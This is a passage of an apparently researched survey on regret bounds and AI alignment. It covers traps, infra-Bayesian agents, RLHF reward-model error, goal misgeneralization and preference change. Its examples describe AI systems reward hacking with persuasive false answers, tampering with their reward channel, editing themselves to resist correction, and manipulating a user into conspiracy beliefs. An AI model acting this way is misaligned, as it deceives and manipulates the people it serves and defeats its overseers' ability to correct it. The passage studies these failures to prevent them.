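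Low total regret can also hide where errors occur. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) simulated a policy that learns from human rewards over 20,000 generations. The policy's regret fell to about a fifteenth of the lowest regret that a fixed linear policy could reach. Yet in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward a certain action, it took that action more often than the best-fitting linear policy did. After J encounters with such a situation, it takes the action with probability 1/(J + 2), so the probability falls to 1% only after 98 encounters.

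Finally, a regret bound applies only while the agent keeps using the learning rule in the theorem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system able to edit itself could become less sensitive to correction, or lose the hypotheses it would need to learn the right lesson. It might still run its update procedure, but to no effect. Kosoy suggests modeling a change to the agent's code as a move into a state it can never leave, so the problem can be treated as a trap.

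### Why Kosoy wants regret bounds

Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and revised it in 2023. She wants proofs about an AI system before anyone runs it, because there may be only one chance to get it right. She defines intelligence as the ability to pursue goals effectively in an environment that is not fully known, and a regret bound quantifies this ability.

She starts from AIXI, which is optimal only relative to its prior, and wants a guarantee for each environment in a class instead. She argues that an agent's success in our world should not depend on a lucky choice of prior. A theory of intelligence ought to explain how humans, who evolved in a narrow range of surroundings, were able to land on the Moon. She also worries about what she calls "Bayesian paranoia", where a prior like Leike's dogmatic ones keeps an agent from ever trying a harmless action.

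Because of traps, no regret bound can hold across all computable environments. Kosoy informally defines a trap as an action that lowers the long-run value the agent can expect. By this definition, an unavoidable disaster, such as the heat death of the universe, does not involve a trap.

Whether a problem contains a trap also depends on how the modeler describes uncertainty. In the two-door problem, every agent has large regret in environment A or B. If a single environment instead uses a fair coin to place the good door, no policy can do better than chance, so no agent has any regret. Yet an agent in this environment has the same prospects as one that considers A and B equally likely. A modeler can thus get a better regret bound by treating ignorance as chance, but this doesn't make anyone safer.

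An advisor who knows the traps solves part of the problem, but Kosoy concedes that the advisor must also have learned about them somehow. Children learn about dangers from their parents, but humanity as a whole had no parent. In 2018 she suggested that people may simply live in a favorable environment, where a small group can hardly lead everyone into a trap. Human history would then resemble learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. She added that this hypothesis is not encouraging about AI, because a powerful AI system might well be able to lead everyone into a trap. The 2023 version still lists traps among the key problems, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls them a big open question that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory can yet answer.

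Excluding traps would not guarantee fast learning. Suppose an agent must enter a 30-digit binary password to get any reward, and can try again after each failure. If it knew the password, it could reach the reward from any position in fewer than 60 steps, but without it the agent needs about 16 billion steps on average. Kosoy uses such games to show that an environment can have a short description and a small diameter and still take an extremely long time to learn.

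### The steering of a civilization

In a 2018 discussion of these ideas, one commenter objected that asymptotic optimality suits bounded optimization problems but not steering a civilization. People did not learn to avoid nuclear war by trial and error. To deal with CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, they used scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. The commenter preferred an agent that maximizes expected utility under a good fixed prior, as AIXI does, even without a guarantee that it would succeed across a broad class of environments. Learning theory might help find such a prior, but the commenter did not expect it to produce an algorithm that anyone should trust with big decisions.

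The commenter applied this to Thompson sampling. If an agent assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, it samples this hypothesis and acts on it in about one of every 20 learning intervals. Unless evidence lowers that probability, the chance of a war within 20 intervals is 64%.

Kosoy replied that by "learning" she means only that the agent does not know the environment at first. An agent with good reason to think nuclear war is bad doesn't need to test it, and she expected a suitable algorithm to discard the pro-war hypothesis before acting on it, though she only sketched how. She wanted to formalize an environment that can be explored in layers, where the agent learns enough from each layer to recognize the traps in the next. She also pointed out that governments acted on CFCs after some damage was visible, so the case has little bearing on dangers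 that people must handle correctly the first time.

The disagreement was partly about terminology. Kosoy's guarantee is asymptotic in the discount factor, not in time, so it counts lasting damage from the first step on and is much stricter than the asymptotic optimality that makes a curious agent try everything. The commenter also objected that an algorithm that works only in environments with safe layers would not be safe to run in the real world. Kosoy admitted that her assumption might amount to little more than assuming that the agent can learn.

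The commenter seems right about what to run, because a regret bound that depends on safe layers offers no assurance until someone shows that the real world has them. But the commenter's alternative has the same gap, because nobody knows how to specify a prior that is right about traps.

### When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

Most regret bounds assume realizability, meaning the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. An agent that interacts with people and other AI systems can hardly meet this condition, because it would need a complete model of things as complex as itself.

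*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of how badly an agent can fail when the true environment is not among its hypotheses. Suppose one action loses a point per step and the other loses nothing, and all the agent's hypotheses are bandits in which each observation is 0 or 1. The agent takes the losing action until the observations stop alternating between 0 and 1, then takes the other action forever. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, so the expected loss is less than three points. But if the true environment does alternate, the agent loses a point at every step forever. Its regret is linear even though the environment has no trap, since the agent could switch actions at any step. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies a similar idea to alignment. An AI system that updates its beliefs within a wrong model of the world may settle permanently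 on a misaligned action, and its safety is guaranteed only if every action it could settle on is aligned.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses that leave some things open. A hypothesis H is a set of environments instead of a single one. For example, it might fix every second observation and allow anything in between. The agent judges a policy by its value in the worst environment in the set, so its regret is

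max over π of [ min over μ in H of V(π, μ) ] − min over μ in H of V(L, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the value of policy π in environment μ. If this regret is small and the true environment is anywhere in H, the learner gets almost as much as the best possible guarantee.

The problem of the two doors remains if one hypothesis contains only environment A and another only B, because the agent still can't have low regret for both. If a single hypothesis contains both environments and a third action gives a reward of 0.6 per step, that is the most the agent can guarantee. An agent that takes this action has no infra-Bayesian regret, although it gets 0.4T less reward than it would from the good door. The theory gives a principled reason for the cautious choice, but only because it compares the agent with the best guaranteed reward, which is lower than the reward from the good door.

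*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems in which the state doesn't change. In one experiment, two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the higher probability also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a fixed probability for this and always take the action that looks best.

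| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Its caution increases its regret when most worlds are safe. Judging from the figures, each run lasts 100 steps, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the poorer arm 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear. They call the problem a "trap bandit", but the agent has the same two arms after losing 1,000 points. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can cope with a wrong prior about rare large losses,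 but it doesn't test irreversible losses.

They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to a prediction of the agent's policy. One box always contains $1, and another contains $10 only if a predictor expects the agent to leave the first box behind. The agent correctly left the $1 box behind whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. The case is relevant to alignment because people also anticipate what an AI system will do, but the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance and had nothing to learn.

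Stronger theoretical results exist for restricted problems. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower regret bounds for bandits with hypotheses of this kind, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to some MDPs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) considers whether several AI systems acting for different groups of users can all have low regret at the same time. According to that paper, guarantees are often much harder to get without realizability, and requiring them can make an easy problem in ordinary supervised learning computationally intractable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the general guarantees so far as "pretty weak", and the theory as a possible step in the right direction.

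AISI asks for a regret bound that stays sublinear even if the environment both contains traps and lies outside the agent's hypotheses. It suggests password games as a test and knows of no earlier work on the question. The two-door example rules out such a bound for unrestricted environments, so any solution needs a further assumption, such as access to a mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves regret of order T^(2/3+ε) against the best of several mentors without assuming ergodicity.

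### Low error in a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of a system's answers, then train the system to score well on that model. The reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to high regret.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 in the data is persuasive but false. Its intended reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 1. All other answers have an intended reward of 0.8, and the reward model predicts this exactly. Its average error on the data is 0.0001. The policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the false answer, so it has no regret under the learned reward and a regret of 0.8 per answer under the intended one.

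Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀. The best policy under the penalty gives answer a with a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × e^(r̂(a)/β)

where r̂ is the learned reward and β the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the false answer remains rare, at about 0.07%. With β = 0.02, its share rises to 69%. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points to this exponential reweighting as the reason why the usual measure of fit does not match the purpose of a reward model. It derives regret bounds from a measure that gives more weight to the answers the final policy prefers.

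More data from the original policy does not solve the problem in general. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that as the policy changes during training, a reward model fitted to the original policy's answers becomes inconsistent, meaning that its estimates may not approach the right values no matter how large the sample is. Refitting the model every few updates, with more weight on the answers that the current policy favors, improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't help with kinds of answers that nobody has judged.

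*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that if nothing is known about how the observed reward relates to the true one, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. For each environment, there is another with the same observations and observed rewards but with the true rewards reversed. A policy's regrets in the two environments add up to the maximum, as in the example with the two doors, but here the agent lacks information about the reward instead of the transitions.

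Irreversibility doesn't cause this problem. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for an agent that doesn't know which of many reward functions is the true one. In its simplest example, the agent can move freely between two states, only one of which is valuable. Because it doesn't know which, its best policy is to alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value. The chatbot can likewise start each conversation afresh. Ergodicity guarantees that these agents can undo a mistake, but they can't notice one. Assuming ergodicity only hides the problem, because a theorem about ergodic MDPs then guarantees that the agent will approach the best policy for the wrong reward.

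AISI asks whether an agent that can't identify the intended reward could at least learn lower and upper limits for it, tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. For example, if one possible answer were false and had a lower limit of 0, while the others had a lower limit of 0.7, an agent that maximized the lower limit would avoid the false answer. The limits would have to be correct even for answers unlike those in the data.

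### A goal that fits only the training environment

An agent trained on a correct reward may still learn the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner. In mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, it still navigates competently, but to the corner instead of the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

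Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average return at most 0.01 below the optimum, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse may get a return of 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than the tolerated error, some policy within that error pursues the wrong goal after deployment.

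*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a reason to expect such policies. Alignment guarantees usually assume that training gets close to an optimal and safe policy, but learning with limited data may favor a simpler policy with higher regret. For example, "go to the corner" is plausibly a simpler policy than "find the cheese".

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax regret as a remedy. A policy that sees the whole maze could in principle be optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within 0.01 of zero, the mouse falls at most 0.01 short of the optimal return in any maze, however the mix of mazes changes. They train the mouse with unsupervised environment design, in which a teacher program chooses the mazes. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the teacher can raise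 the mouse's regret by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

They tested this in three grid worlds. One was the maze with the corner, and in another the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce during training but plentiful afterwards, so an agent could learn to collect them for their own sake. In the corner and key tasks, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one, while in the dish task 1% was enough.

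When 1% of levels in the corner task were revealing, all the regret-based methods succeeded. The strongest method, which edits levels to make new ones and calculates the exact regret, succeeded in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. When it had to estimate regret from the best return so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task, because the agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance. If training contained no revealing levels, the method could work only if its edits could create them.

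The theorem therefore applies only to situations the teacher can produce, and only if the reward is correct in those situations. A developer who could list every relevant situation and score it correctly would already have solved much of the problem.

A lack of ergodicity doesn't cause this failure either, since each maze is a separate episode and the mouse can try again. But ergodicity can hide the failure. If the mouse kept learning from the true reward after deployment and could recover from each mistake, its average regret would go to zero whichever goal it started with. A regret bound for this case would be correct, but we couldn't use it to learn which goal the mouse had when it was deployed. That goal matters if the first mistake is permanent, or if the developers stop training at deployment, as in these experiments.

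### When the agent changes the yardstick

Regret needs a fixed reward to score both the learner and the comparator. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can change what people want. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Before he is influenced, Bob rates each exposure at −100. Once influenced, he rates each at +100. If the system stops exposing him to them, he returns to his original views.

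Suppose that doing nothing always counts as 0. Over ten steps, the two simplest policies then have the following regret.

| Whose preferences count | Regret of never influencing | Regret of always influencing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original ones | 0 | 1,000 |
| Those of the influenced Bob | 1,000 | 0 |
| Those he has at each moment | 800 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this "normatively ambiguous" because no policy is optimal under every set of preferences the person could come to have. There is therefore no single comparator, so the regret of either policy has no definite value. Policy regret accounts for how people react to the system, but it does not solve this problem because it needs a given way to score those reactions.

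The problem in Bob's case does not stem from irreversibility, since the system can undo its influence at any time. Permanent changes make the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a system can permanently change a person's preferences, and the long-run average reward afterwards is higher than it could ever be without the change, then over a long enough horizon the system must make the change to maximize reward as judged by the person's preferences at each moment. Suppose a user's satisfaction averages 0.6 per step when the system leaves their preferences alone, and would average 0.7 after a permanent change. Leaving them alone has a regret of 0.1T over T steps, so a system with a no-regret guarantee for this reward will eventually influence the user, if it can find out how.

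Shortening the horizon does not solve the problem in general. A recommender that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which brings immediate reward but later loses the user's trust. Using the user's initial preferences as a fixed standard makes regret well defined, but it can lock in views that the user would have outgrown, or even make the user miserable. In one example, an assistant turns Derek into a poet because that is what he initially wants most, and he then hates being one.

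An agent may also tamper with the channel that delivers its reward. Kosoy treats this kind of corruption as a special case of a trap, at least where the agent has to reach its goals without entering a corrupt state. Ergodicity does matter here, because later feedback can expose the corruption unless it is permanent, in which case the agent never sees an accurate reward again. An advisor who avoids corrupt states, as in delegative reinforcement learning, can help, but that wouldn't settle which of Bob's preferences the agent should serve.

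Two papers from 2026 address changing preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* observes that alignment methods assume stable preferences, either by targeting a fixed set of values or by adapting to what the user currently seems to want. *Constructive Alignment* argues that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, and that alignment should therefore include measuring and governing this influence.

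Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals comes close to a regret guarantee. It requires the system to do at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have, so regret relative to inaction must be zero or less under each set. This requirement is well defined even if the person's preferences change. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets it is to do nothing.
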